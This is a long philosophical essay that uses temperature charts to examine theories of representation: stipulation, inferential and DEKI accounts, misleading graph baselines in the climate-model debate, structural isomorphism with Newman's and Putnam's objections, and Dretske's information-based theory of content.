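Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, related by F = 1.8C + 32. The ratio of two temperatures on such a scale depends on where its zero is. An afternoon at 20 °C has twice the Celsius temperature of a morning at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. If the air cooled from 20 to 15 °C that evening, the earlier rise of 10 degrees was twice the fall of 5 degrees. In Fahrenheit, the rise was 18 degrees and the fall 9, which is the same ratio. The added 32 disappears when we subtract one temperature from another, and the 1.8 cancels when we divide one difference by another.

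The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so ratios of temperatures in kelvin are meaningful. The afternoon, at 293.15 K, is about 3.5 per cent hotter than the morning, at 283.15 K.

The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a convention, but convention can't turn an ordinal scale into an interval scale. Mercury and alcohol thermometers ranked temperatures in the same order, but differences that were equal on one could be unequal on the other. Near freezing, a water thermometer gets even the order wrong, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. Chang describes how scientists had to correct instruments and theories against each other over a long period before they could treat degrees as equal steps.

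### What stipulation leaves out

A mapping from temperatures to heights doesn't determine which station's air a line represents, because the same line might match the temperatures at many other stations. Callender and Cohen would say that people settle this by stipulation, just as people who can already think about Madagascar can make a salt shaker, or almost anything else, stand for it. They think all other representations derive from mental ones, so only mental representation needs a deep explanation.

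Some philosophers doubt that stipulation is this powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares stipulation to Humpty Dumpty's announcement in Lewis Carroll's story that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". It isn't obvious that saying so gives the word that meaning.

Suppose that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar, the pepper mill stands for Mozambique, and right means east. If the shaker is to the right of the mill, a diner can infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. The diner learns something true only because whoever arranged the table already knew the geography. Stipulating a target and a key doesn't make the vehicle vary with the target. A thermograph's line does vary with the temperature, so it can record Tuesday's temperature without anyone already knowing it.

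*Inferential* accounts define representation partly by the conclusions people can draw from it. Mauricio Suárez proposed in 2004 that something represents a target only if it points towards the target and lets competent, informed people draw specific conclusions about it. Gabriele Contessa later distinguished *valid* inferences, which follow the rules for interpreting the representation, from *sound* ones, whose conclusions are also true. If the observer has set the pen three degrees too high, the inference from the chart to "the air was at 24 °C" is valid but not sound. The chart still represents the air, so this account allows for error.

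Suárez offered no general explanation of what makes these inferences possible, because he thought that the answer differs from case to case and that a theory of representation need not supply it. His critics object that this is what they wanted the theory to explain.

### DEKI, applied to one chart

In *Scientific Representation* (2022), James Nguyen and Roman Frigg reject both resemblance and inferential accounts and propose their own, called DEKI after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Before any of these, someone has to interpret an object as a certain kind of representation, here a sheet of inked paper as a temperature chart. That interpretation is enough to make the novelist's chart of an invented island a temperature chart, much as a drawing of a unicorn is a unicorn-picture, although there is nothing for it to stand for.

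*Denotation* determines which target the chart represents. Once the observer writes the station's name and the date on the sheet, the chart represents the air over that field in that week.

In Goodman's terms, an object *exemplifies* a property when it has the property and also refers to it. A tailor's swatch has a colour, a texture and a size, but it is a sample only of the colour and texture. Similarly, the chart exemplifies the height of its line against the grid but not the weight of its paper. At two o'clock on Tuesday, for example, this height might be 26.0 on the printed scale.

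*Keying-up* converts the exemplified property into one that the target could have. Here the key combines the thermograph's calibration with the correction for the sun, and it turns a pen reading of 26.0 into an air temperature of 24.0 °C.

In *imputation*, the observer attributes this property to the target, taking the air over the field to have been at 24.0 °C at two o'clock. A trainee could do the same calculation as an exercise without attributing anything to the air. If the observer attributes 24.0 °C to the air when it was really at 21 °C, the chart misrepresents the air.

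Because the key is a separate step, a vehicle needn't resemble its target in the respect that matters. Nguyen and Frigg describe a shipbuilder who tows a scale model of the liner SS Monterey through a tank to find out how powerful an engine the ship needs. If the model is a hundredth of the ship's length, towing it at 1 metre per second produces the wave pattern that the ship makes at 10 metres per second. To find the ship's resistance due to waves, the shipbuilder has to multiply the model's by about a million, and friction follows a different rule. Someone who multiplied everything by a hundred would draw false conclusions from a good model. People choose the key, but in a case like this physics determines which keys give true results.

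DEKI improves on the bare inferential account by explaining where the inferences come from, but the key must still be worked out in each case. DEKI also needs people to denote and impute, so it assumes, without explaining how, that they can already think about the air.

### Correct points on a misleading graph

A chart with an explicit key and no plotting errors can still leave people with false beliefs. In *How do you assert a graph* (2024), the philosopher of science Corey Dethier presents three graphs of the same global temperatures from 1850 to 2017, all plotted accurately. Temperatures rise rapidly on the graph with an ordinary vertical axis, seem to fall on the one with an inverted axis, and seem hardly to change on the one whose axis covers a much wider range of temperatures.

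Dethier compares the dots to sentences, which can be true or false, and the axes to a language, which can't. He argues that someone who presents a graph still has to answer for both, because most viewers have to take the choice of scale on trust, just as they do the data. On his account, the presenter vouches that the framing should lead this audience to true conclusions and that the content is accurate as the framing presents it.

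Some inaccuracies in a graph are acceptable because viewers know not to take them literally. A smoothed curve through about two thousand years of temperatures passes through many points that match no actual year, but viewers can see that it shows the trend. If someone quietly lowered about 60 of the roughly 2,100 original points to make recent warming look milder, far more of the graph would be correct than with the smoothed curve, but the change would still be dishonest. Honesty also depends on the audience. A scientist may leave some uncertainties off a graph for a policymaker whose decision doesn't depend on them, but not for one who would want to know about them.

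Dethier's main real example is a graph that John Christy, a climate scientist who disputes the mainstream view of global warming, showed to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2016. It plotted temperatures in the mid-troposphere, a layer of the atmosphere several kilometres up. The average of the climate models rose well above the satellite and balloon measurements.

Climate scientists usually plot such temperatures as differences from a *baseline*, such as the average over some period. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2016), in *Comparing models to the satellite datasets*, gives the trends for 1979 to 2015. The models' average warmed by 0.210 °C per decade and one satellite record, UAH, by 0.072 °C. Over 36 years the difference comes to about 0.50 °C. How large the gap looks depends on where the baseline makes the two trend lines meet:

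| Where the trend lines meet | Models minus satellites, 1979 | Models minus satellites, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 0.00 °C | +0.50 °C |
| Midpoint | −0.25 °C | +0.25 °C |
| 2015 | −0.50 °C | 0.00 °C |

The models seem to get steadily worse in the top row and steadily better in the bottom row, though both rows show the same data. Changing the baseline adds one constant to the models' line and a different constant to the satellites' line. The distance between the lines in any one year therefore depends on the baseline, but that distance changes by 0.50 °C whichever baseline is used.

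Christy made his lines meet in 1979. He defended this by comparing the lines to runners in a race, who must start together if we want to see who is fastest. Climate Audit's *Gavin Schmidt and Reference Period “Trickery”* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to Schmidt's side of the dispute, adds that Carl Mears used a similar early baseline to make changes easier to see. Mears was a longstanding opponent of Christy's and did not blame the models for the discrepancy. The defence is reasonable if the question is which line rose faster. Christy's choice of baseline did not create the difference in trends, and Schmidt agreed that his own graphs still showed a discrepancy.

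But Christy used the graph to argue that the models were wrong, and viewers can't judge that claim without knowing how much disagreement to expect. Runs of the same model differ because the weather in them differs, and satellite records differ because research groups process the data in different ways. Another satellite record, RSS, shows warming of 0.129 °C per decade, and using it would cut the 0.50 °C difference to 0.29 °C. Schmidt thought the graph's biggest fault was that it didn't show this uncertainty in the observations. When he shaded in the range that covers 95 per cent of model runs, the observations fell almost entirely inside it.

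The missing ranges may have contributed more than the baseline to the contrast between Christy's and Schmidt's graphs. Dethier's *The Case of the Mislabeled Axis* (2024) attributes most of the contrast to the baseline, but when Climate Audit redrew Christy's graph for the tropics with a baseline that Schmidt had used, its author thought that the visual impression hardly changed.

Dethier argues that Christy's graph is false as well as misleading. With an ordinary 1979 baseline, a point at 0.239 for 1980 means that 1980 was 0.239 °C warmer than 1979. Christy instead shifted each series until its trend line passed through zero in 1979. His points therefore show differences from the trend line's 1979 value, which nobody measured, but the axis is labelled as if they were ordinary temperatures. A note on the graph mentioned the method, so one could reply that Christy had told readers he was using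 an unusual convention. Dethier calls his own objection largely pedantic, since the graph looks much like one with an ordinary 1979 baseline.

The models' average would have warmed by 0.210 °C per decade, and the UAH record by 0.072 °C, whichever baseline Christy chose. A thermograph's units and direction are also conventions. The manufacturer can print the sheet in Celsius or Fahrenheit and could have put the warm end at the bottom. But once these are fixed, the line's accuracy is not a matter of convention. If the pen stood at 24 °C when the air was at 21 °C, the record is wrong.

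An observer who finds that the pen is always three degrees too high can recalibrate by adopting a new key that subtracts three degrees. The new key applies to every later reading, so any of those readings could still be wrong. If the observer instead checked a better thermometer each time and chose a new correction for each reading, any line would come out accurate, but the observer would learn nothing from it about the air that the thermometer hadn't already shown.

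## Does sharing a structure with a process make a record about it?

A thermograph's line rises when the air warms and falls when it cools, so people can use it to learn how the temperature changed. Many philosophers have thought that this match also helps explain why the line is about the air, and they have tried to say exactly what kind of match it is.

### The case for structure

Ordinary resemblance is too narrow to explain how a diagram can represent a process. In *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), the American philosopher Robert Cummins gives the example of a diagram by Galileo, which shows that two bodies cover the same distance in a time t. One accelerates steadily from rest to a speed v, and the other travels at a constant speed of v/2. Galileo drew a triangle for the first body and a rectangle of equal height for the second. The height stands for t, the triangle's base for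 v, and the rectangle's base, which is half as long, for v/2. The areas then stand for the distances. The triangle's area is ½ × v × t and the rectangle's is (v/2) × t, so the two bodies travel equally far.

No line in the diagram shows where either body went. Cummins suggests that the diagram works because the laws of geometry constrain its lines and areas the same way the laws of motion constrain times, speeds and distances. Similarly, heights on a thermograph chart stand for temperatures, lengths for times and slopes for rates of warming or cooling, though the marks themselves are not warm or cold.

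Chris Swoyer introduced the term "surrogative reasoning" in 1991. He argued that such reasoning is possible because a representation and its target share a structure, and that many kinds of representation depend on this shared structure.

The simplest version of the theory requires an *isomorphism*, a mapping that pairs the items in two domains one to one, with none left over, so that items in one domain stand in a relation exactly when their counterparts stand in the corresponding relation. The British mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gave the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If someone draws a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two people who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots don't resemble people and pencil lines don't resemble acquaintance.

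The philosopher Steven French has extended this idea to paintings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats pictorial representation as a perceived match between the structure of the painted surface and that of a visual field. Some philosophers of cognitive science have extended it to the mind. *Structural representations* defends the view that mental representations rest on structural similarity and differ from mere detectors. A frost alarm, which rings whenever the temperature falls below zero, is a simple detector. A thermograph's line shows how fast the air cooled and when the danger of frost had passed, neither of which can be worked out from the alarm's ringing.

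### Direction, accidents and errors

If a chart is isomorphic to a week's temperatures, the temperatures are also isomorphic to the chart, but they don't represent it. The chart is also isomorphic to itself, though charts don't normally represent themselves. Goodman raised the same two objections to explaining representation as resemblance.

Some defenders therefore replace isomorphism with *homomorphism*, which also preserves relations but can map several items to the same place. On a weekly chart, the pen line is about a quarter of an hour wide, so many moments correspond to one place on the paper. The moments stay in order, but the mapping cannot be reversed to recover a single moment from a place. However, every structure has a homomorphism to itself, so on this account the chart would still represent itself.

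A perfect match can also be an accident. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls over sand and happens to leave a track resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has no causal connection with Churchill and isn't trying to draw him. Putnam concluded that the track doesn't represent Churchill, although somebody might later see it as a picture of him. Likewise, an ant with ink on its feet could cross a blank thermograph sheet and leave exactly the line that the instrument drew from last week's air temperatures.

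Bernhard Riemann and others studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if sharing a structure were enough for representation, we would have to say that Riemann discovered general relativity.

Nor does a structure usually belong to only one possible target. Consider a pendulum making small swings and an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil but no resistance. Both obey the equation

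d²x/dt² = −ω²x

For the pendulum, x is the angle of the swing and ω² (omega squared) is the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. For the circuit, x is the charge on the capacitor and ω² is 1 divided by the product of the coil's inductance and the capacitance. If an engineer chooses the components so that ω is the same in both, a single wavy curve fits the pendulum and the circuit equally well, so its shape can't make it about one and not the other.

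The theory also has trouble explaining how a representation can be wrong. Ptolemy's followers and Copernicus's followers pictured the motions of the planets so differently that at least one side's picture was unlike the real motions. Cummins observes that if a picture had to match those motions to be about them, that side would not have been thinking about the planets at all, and there would have been no dispute.

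A strict isomorphism theory has further trouble explaining how a thermograph's record can be wrong. Suppose friction holds the pen still for an hour while the air cools by two degrees. The line then lacks the structure of that hour's temperatures, so the theory implies that it doesn't represent them, when we would normally say that it represents them wrongly. Now suppose the observer has set the pen three degrees too high. The line still matches every rise, fall and difference in temperature, although every reading is false. We could count the printed degrees as part of the structure, but then the match fails at every point, and the theory implies that this line doesn't represent the temperatures either.

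*Partial* isomorphism relaxes the requirement. When billiard balls model a gas, their masses and velocities correspond to those of the atoms, their colours correspond to nothing, and scientists may not yet know whether some of their other features correspond to anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory lets a model represent a gas even though only some of the model's features have known counterparts. This helps with models that leave things out, but it is less clear how it helps with models that distort, as the stuck pen does.

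### Three temperatures and three books

Whether two things share a structure is often not a definite question, although we have treated it as one so far. Newman showed this in response to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that structure is all we can know about the world beyond our perceptions.

Suppose the temperature at noon was 12 °C on Monday, 18 °C on Tuesday and 15 °C on Wednesday. Tuesday was warmer than both other days, and Wednesday was warmer than Monday. A shelf holds an atlas, a cookbook and a novel. We can pair Monday with the atlas, Tuesday with the cookbook and Wednesday with the novel, and define a relation S that the cookbook bears to both other books, the novel bears to the atlas, and no other book bears to another. One day was then warmer than another if and only if the first day's book bears S to the second day's book, so the shelf has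 the same structure as the temperatures.

The recipe is completely general. If R is any relation on one collection, and f is a rule that pairs its members one-to-one with the members of another, we can define

S = {(f(x), f(y)) : x bears R to y}

and the two collections will share a structure. The recipe uses no fact about the books except that there are three of them. Counting each book paired with itself, three books form nine ordered pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations of this sort among them. Six of these rank the books from top to bottom. Whatever order three different temperatures come in next week, one of the six will match it.

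Requiring more shared structure doesn't help. If we want the sizes of the temperature differences to match too, we can assign 18 to the cookbook, 15 to the novel and 12 to the atlas, and define "differs twice as much" for books by those numbers.

So if we are told only that these books share the structure of the temperatures under some relation, we learn only how many books there are. Newman argued similarly that if Russell were right, we could know almost nothing about the unperceived world except how many things it contains. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to every theory that explains perception by its causes.

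Newman held that, despite this result, a claim about structure is informative when it concerns a relation we have already specified. For example, the claim that the cookbook is thicker than the novel, and the novel thicker than the atlas, is about the books and may be false. A thermograph chart also has a specified relation, "higher on the sheet than".

The difficulty also applies to the target's own structure. A mathematical isomorphism holds between sets of objects with relations on them, and the air over a field is not a set. Someone has to decide whether its parts are minutes or seconds, cubic metres or molecules, and which relations among them to consider. Alistair Isaac (2019) responds that we should understand philosophers and scientists as speaking allegorically when they appeal to isomorphism outside mathematics.

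### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 Putnam used a similar construction to attack the theory that having a mind means running the right program. He argued that every ordinary physical object, including a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind, called a *finite-state automaton*. Such a program consists of a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

David Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Outside influences keep changing a rock slightly, so Putnam assumed that it is never in the same total physical state twice. If we follow the rock from 12:00 to 12:07, we can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. For a program that alternates between two states, A and B, we can match A to "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B to "s₂ or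 s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the program requires. Since we choose the correspondence after seeing what the rock does, we could have matched it to any other program of this kind. So if running the right program were enough for a mind, rocks would have minds.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle made the same point about the wall behind him. He said that a big enough wall contains a pattern of molecular movements isomorphic to the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. Researchers have since run into a version of this problem when looking for algorithms inside artificial neural networks.

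Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only a *trace*, the sequence of states in one run. To run a program, a system must also be such that it would behave correctly in circumstances that never arise. If the program moves from A to B, the system must move to a B-state whenever it is in an A-state, however it got there. If the program has a rule taking C to D, the system must have a state for C from which it would go to D, even if C never comes up. Putnam's argument doesn't show that a rock would still have matched the program if a lorry had driven past at 12:03.

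However, Chalmers found that even an object with just a clock and a dial can meet this requirement. Suppose the clock passes reliably through a long series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states stand for A, B, A, B and so on. When it is at 2, they stand for C, D and whatever follows D. Then if the object had been in a C-state, it would have gone on to a D-state. If we ignore what happens when the clock runs down, the object runs every program that takes no input. A thermograph more or less does too, since its clockwork can serve as the clock and its adjusting screw as the dial.

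Programs that take input are harder to match, but a system that stores all its inputs can still pass the test too easily. Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. If the machine also has a dial and a memory of its inputs, it counts as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

Chalmers concluded that such programs have too little structure, because each state is a single undivided item. He proposed instead describing a computation as many parts, each changing depending on the others, and requiring each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A false match would then require every region to contain a record of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original size.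 This rules out rocks and walls, but not impossibly large systems that most people would still not count as running the program. Chalmers left open what further condition would exclude them.

Searle had already granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that a physical state counts as a symbol only because someone treats it as one, since zeros and ones are not physical features like mass. Chalmers agreed that observers can choose among several computational descriptions of the same object, but held that each description is objectively true or false.

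Mark Bishop (2002) argued in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the trace of a given program's run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. How much this matters depends on whether a theory of mind can ignore what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's worry that blocking a connection the system isn't using would change what it would have done, but it seems implausible that this could remove its consciousness.

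### Which matches count?

The books, the rock and the ant's track all match something, but we are inclined to deny that they represent it. It is hard to find a condition that excludes them and keeps the thermograph.

Newman considered admitting only "real" relations. He called a relation *fictitious* if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, like S on the bookshelf. But real relations are easy to create. If someone sticks labels numbered 18, 15 and 12 on the cookbook, the novel and the atlas, "has a higher number on its label than" is a real relation, and it gives the same structure. The defender then has to exclude this relation as trivial, and Newman saw no way to tell trivial relations from important ones if we know only the world's structure.

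In the 1980s the American philosopher David Lewis gave a more ambitious version of this reply. He held that some properties and relations are objectively more natural than others, and that meanings attach to the natural ones where they can. This excludes S and probably the labels. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural physical states could rule out the rock. Even if one could, natural relations can match by accident. "Thicker than" is a natural relation among books, and the cookbook may happen to be the thickest. The ant's line on the thermograph sheet has the same natural relations among its heights as a genuine record.

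We could instead require that the target caused the match. The air moved the pen, but it had no effect on the ant or the books. Chalmers's condition concerns how a system's own states follow one another, but a similar condition for records would be that if the air had been two degrees cooler at two o'clock, the line would have been two degrees lower there. This condition holds for a working thermograph and fails for the ant's track. It also holds for a pen set three degrees too high, because that line still rises and falls with the air temperature.

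This excludes accidental matches but still leaves too many things the line could be about. The line depends in much the same way on the coil, the air in the screen and the air over the field, and we can't tell from its shape or from this dependence which of them it is about.

Other philosophers require that something *use* the match. Nicholas Shea makes such use part of his theory of mental representation, and *Structural representations* describes structural similarity as a "fuel of success" for the system that uses it. Suppose a gardener covers her seedlings earlier on evenings when the line falls steeply. If someone secretly redrew the line with its hours shuffled, she would cover the seedlings at the wrong times and lose more of them. So the match between the line and the temperature helps explain her success. She couldn't use the bookshelf this way, because she would first need to know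 the temperatures to work out which relation among the books matched them.

How someone uses a record narrows down its target, but this depends on what they need to know as well as on the record's structure. On most evenings the air in the screen and the air over the field cool together, so the gardener's success doesn't show which of the two the chart represents. On a sunny, still afternoon, though, the screen may be two degrees warmer than the field. The same line would then mislead her about her seedlings but serve an engineer testing the screen, because she needs the field's temperature and the engineer needs the screen's.

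### What structure can still explain

Mauricio Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*, separates the *means* of representation from its *constituents*. The means are whatever people use to learn about a target from a representation. The constituents are what make it a representation of that target. He accepts that similarity and isomorphism are common means but denies that they are constituents. In a related paper, he discusses a graph of a bridge and argues that we have to ask what makes the graph a representation of the bridge before we ask how truthfully it represents the bridge.

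Many defenders of structural theories have moved some way towards this position. Bas van Fraassen, Otávio Bueno and French say that representation also depends on how people use a model. On such a theory, someone represents the air with a chart by proposing that the two share a structure. The proposal has a direction because it uses the chart to make a claim about the air. It can also be false, so the chart can misrepresent the air. But then the person's proposal determines what the chart represents, and the isomorphism serves as a standard of accuracy.

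Some philosophers still give structure or similarity a larger role. Michel Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, holds that representing takes a user, a context and a target, and that it can succeed only if structure passes from the target to the thing that represents it. Michael Poznic argues that Suárez's objections leave room for the stronger claim that something is a scientific representation of a target only if it is similar to the target in relevant respects and to a specific degree. Under Poznic's condition, we have to decide how bad a chart can be before it stops being a chart of the air. Ghins's condition is easier to accept, because nobody could learn how the air had changed from a line that had none of the air's structure.

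Suppose a clerk swaps the labels on temperature charts from two weather stations. The line on each chart still has the structure of the temperatures that moved the pen, so someone who knew about the swap could use it to tell when the air at the original station cooled. Someone who trusted the label would draw the same conclusions about the wrong station. We might say that each line is still about the air that produced it but is mislabeled, or that it is now about the station on the label and represents it badly. The line has the same structure under either description.

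## Is carrying information enough?

If a clerk swaps the labels on two temperature charts, each trace still depends on the temperature at the station that produced it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that this kind of dependence could explain how anything comes to be about something else. His 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* starts with fuel gauges, tracks in the snow and ringing telephones and works up to human beliefs. His theory rests on *natural information*, which is what one state indicates about another because the two are reliably connected, whether or not anyone reads it.

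Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines this information in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that a thing s is in condition F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

The upright bar means "given", and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading makes that certain. The second half of the definition requires the signal to add something to what the receiver knew. The same signal can therefore carry different information for two people. If a chess player knows that a knight must be on one of two squares, the news that it isn't on the first carries the information that it is on the second. Someone who doesn't know this learns only that the knight isn't on the first square.

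The connection must also be more than a coincidence. In Dretske's example, the thermometer in his room reads 72 °F, and your room happens to be at the same temperature. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because it would have read differently if his room had been warmer or cooler. Information can therefore distinguish between two targets with exactly the same structure, which isomorphism cannot do.

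None of this requires an interpreter. The rings in a tree stump carried information about the tree's age before anyone counted them. Dretske objected to the common view that people impose information on meaningless events. That view takes for granted the ability to interpret, which he wanted to explain. He called information "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". If he was right, some states could have original content, and the content of charts and words could derive from theirs.

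### How reliable must a signal be?

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 90 per cent were enough, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but not together. It might make it 91 per cent probable that the air is freezing and 91 per cent probable that the wind is light, but only 82 per cent probable that both are true. Second, copying would lose information. If a chart indicates the weather with a probability of 91 per cent, and a copy indicates the chart with the same probability, the copy may indicate the weather with a probability of only about 83 per cent, although each step met the standard. Third, information should be able to give us knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know that it is red.

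Real instruments don't seem to meet this standard, since springs weaken and pranksters interfere. Dretske replied that we treat some conditions as fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. He called these *channel conditions*. If we treated every conceivable fault as a real possibility, nothing would carry information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if we counted dust and molecules as things.

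In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), Andrea Scarantino accepts that we can treat a doorbell's wiring as fixed, but points out that children sometimes ring and run away. This possibility is too ordinary to ignore, so a ring isn't certain evidence of a visitor. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's summary, Patrick Suppes had already objected to the requirement of certainty, though he didn't think the mistake was fatal to Dretske's general plan.

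Scarantino proposes that a signal carries information about a condition whenever it changes that condition's probability, given some background data. Dretske's definition combines how much the signal changes the probability with how high the probability is afterwards, and Scarantino separates the two. A signal can make a condition much more likely and still leave it unlikely.

### What a frost alarm tells the gardener

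Suppose that frost comes on 10 per cent of nights, and that a gardener's alarm sounds on 90 per cent of frosty nights and 5 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 nights we would expect:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No frost | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 90 come on frosty nights, so the probability of frost after an alarm is two thirds. On a night without an alarm, it is 10/865, or about 1.2 per cent. By Dretske's definition, an alarm doesn't carry the information that there is frost, unless we treat whatever causes the false alarms as ruled out. By Scarantino's definition, it carries information about frost because it raises the probability of frost from 10 to 67 per cent.

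Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948) provides a way to measure how much the alarm tells the gardener on average. If frost has probability p, her uncertainty about it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A *bit* is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Before she listens for the alarm, her uncertainty about frost is H(0.1), or 0.469 bits. It is 0.918 bits after an alarm and 0.091 after silence. Since the alarm sounds on 13.5 per cent of nights, her average remaining uncertainty is 0.135 × 0.918 + 0.865 × 0.091, or about 0.203 bits. The average reduction, about 0.27 bits, is the *mutual information* between the alarm and the frost.

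An alarm leaves the gardener less certain whether there will be frost, because it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.667. The average doesn't show this. For a single signal, Scarantino uses log₂(P(frost | alarm)/P(frost)), which here is log₂(0.667/0.1), or about 2.7 bits in favour of frost.

Suppose an electrician accidentally reverses the wiring, so that the bell rings whenever it would have been silent and is silent whenever it would have rung. This swaps the two middle columns of the table. If the gardener covers her seedlings whenever the bell rings, she will now cover them on 855 nights without frost and leave them uncovered on 90 nights with it. But the mutual information is still 0.27 bits, so we can't use it to determine which state of the bell is the mistake on a frosty night.

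Mutual information also has no direction. The frost carries as much information about the alarm as the alarm carries about the frost (0.27 bits), but we don't think the frost represents the alarm.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from vision in *Use and usability*. Someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, and reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. It is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though its states carry as much information about position as they did without the glasses, since each position still produces its own state. The person reaches the wrong way because the rest of the system responds to each state as it did before.

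Scarantino's measure for single signals does change when the electrician reverses the wires, since a ring then makes frost less likely. Defining a signal's meaning as whatever it makes more probable would capture this change, but it wouldn't explain error. If the original alarm means only that frost has a probability of two thirds, a mild night doesn't show that it was wrong, because one alarm in three should come on a mild night. The alarm can be false only if it means that there *is* frost, and the probabilities alone don't give it that meaning.

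### No room for error

On Dretske's definition, information must be true. If a belief's content were just the information it carries, no belief could be false. To allow for false beliefs, Dretske said that a belief's content is the information that states of its type came to carry while the believer was learning.

Suppose a teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's mistakes, until some state in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state of that type. This state doesn't carry the information that there is a bird, but it belongs to a type that developed to carry that information, so the child has a false belief.

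The usual objection comes from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, if an aeroplane had flown over on the last day of lessons, it would also have triggered the child's state. Her training therefore fits "bird or distant aeroplane" as well as it fits "bird". Appealing to the teacher's intention that she learn about birds would make the content depend on the teacher's thoughts. Learning also seems to have no clear end point. Robert Cummins adds in *Covariance II* that the theory doesn't cover states people are born with.

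Another proposal is that a state means whatever would cause it in ideal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. Cummins objects that some errors occur even when the perceiver is working properly. A visual system with limited time and memory has to take short cuts, such as assuming that rooms have square corners. An Ames room is built to look square when it isn't, so this normal assumption makes someone looking into it misjudge the heights of the people inside. Including the right background knowledge in the ideal conditions would make the theory circular, because knowledge is itself made up of representations, which the theory is supposed to explain.

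### A cow or a horse on a dark night

Suppose cows trigger a certain state in someone's brain, and a horse on a dark night sometimes triggers it too. We want to say that the state means *cow*, and that the person has mistaken a horse for a cow. But the state is reliably connected with both cows and horses on dark nights. If it means "cow or horse on a dark night", the person hasn't made a mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

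The frost alarm has the same problem. Suppose all 45 false alarms happened on nights when fog wetted the sensor. The alarm then indicates "frost or a wet sensor" with certainty. Unlike "frost", that content meets Dretske's strict standard, and it makes all 135 alarms correct.

The BICEP2 team had to find out which of several possible causes had produced their signal. Here we may already know that the animal was a horse, but we don't know why its presence should make the representation mistaken.

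The disjunction problem can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. The notes to *Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of asking someone, "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The question makes the person think of a dog without giving them a false belief, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs rather than about the question.

A related difficulty, the *distance problem*, is that a state also carries information about the causes between it and its target. The height of a thermograph's line carries information about the air, the coil and the shaft of the pen. It is usually most reliable about the nearest of these, because fewer things can go wrong in between, so a theory that requires certainty favours the pen shaft over the air as what the line represents. Similarly, a visual state that carries information about a cow also carries information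 about the pattern of light on the retina. Neuroscientists meet the same ambiguity in the primary visual cortex, where some cells respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell's activity carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture.

Dretske replied in 1986 that a state can be more closely connected with a distant thing than with any single step along the way. Suppose a frost alarm sounds if either a metal coil or an electronic sensor gets cold. The alarm doesn't indicate that the coil is cold, because the sensor may have triggered it, but it may still reliably indicate cold air. One could object that it indicates "cold coil or cold sensor". Dretske responded that an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, so there is no fixed list of alternatives. Cummins accepts that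 this helps explain how a state can represent a distant thing. He thinks it doesn't help with someone who can't tell mice from shrews, because both animals are equally far away.

Robert Rupert's *best test theory*, which applies only to natural kinds such as cows or gold, holds that a state means the kind that triggers it most efficiently. Suppose someone has seen 10 cows, 9 of which triggered the state, and 1,000 horses, 20 of which did. The theory implies that the state means *cow*, because cows triggered it 90 per cent of the time and horses only 2 per cent. It therefore allows for a great deal of error, since more than two thirds of the triggers were horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a problem case, a child who thinks of pigs more reliably when asked "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than when looking at a pig. If questions count as a natural kind, the theory implies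 that the child's state means the question.

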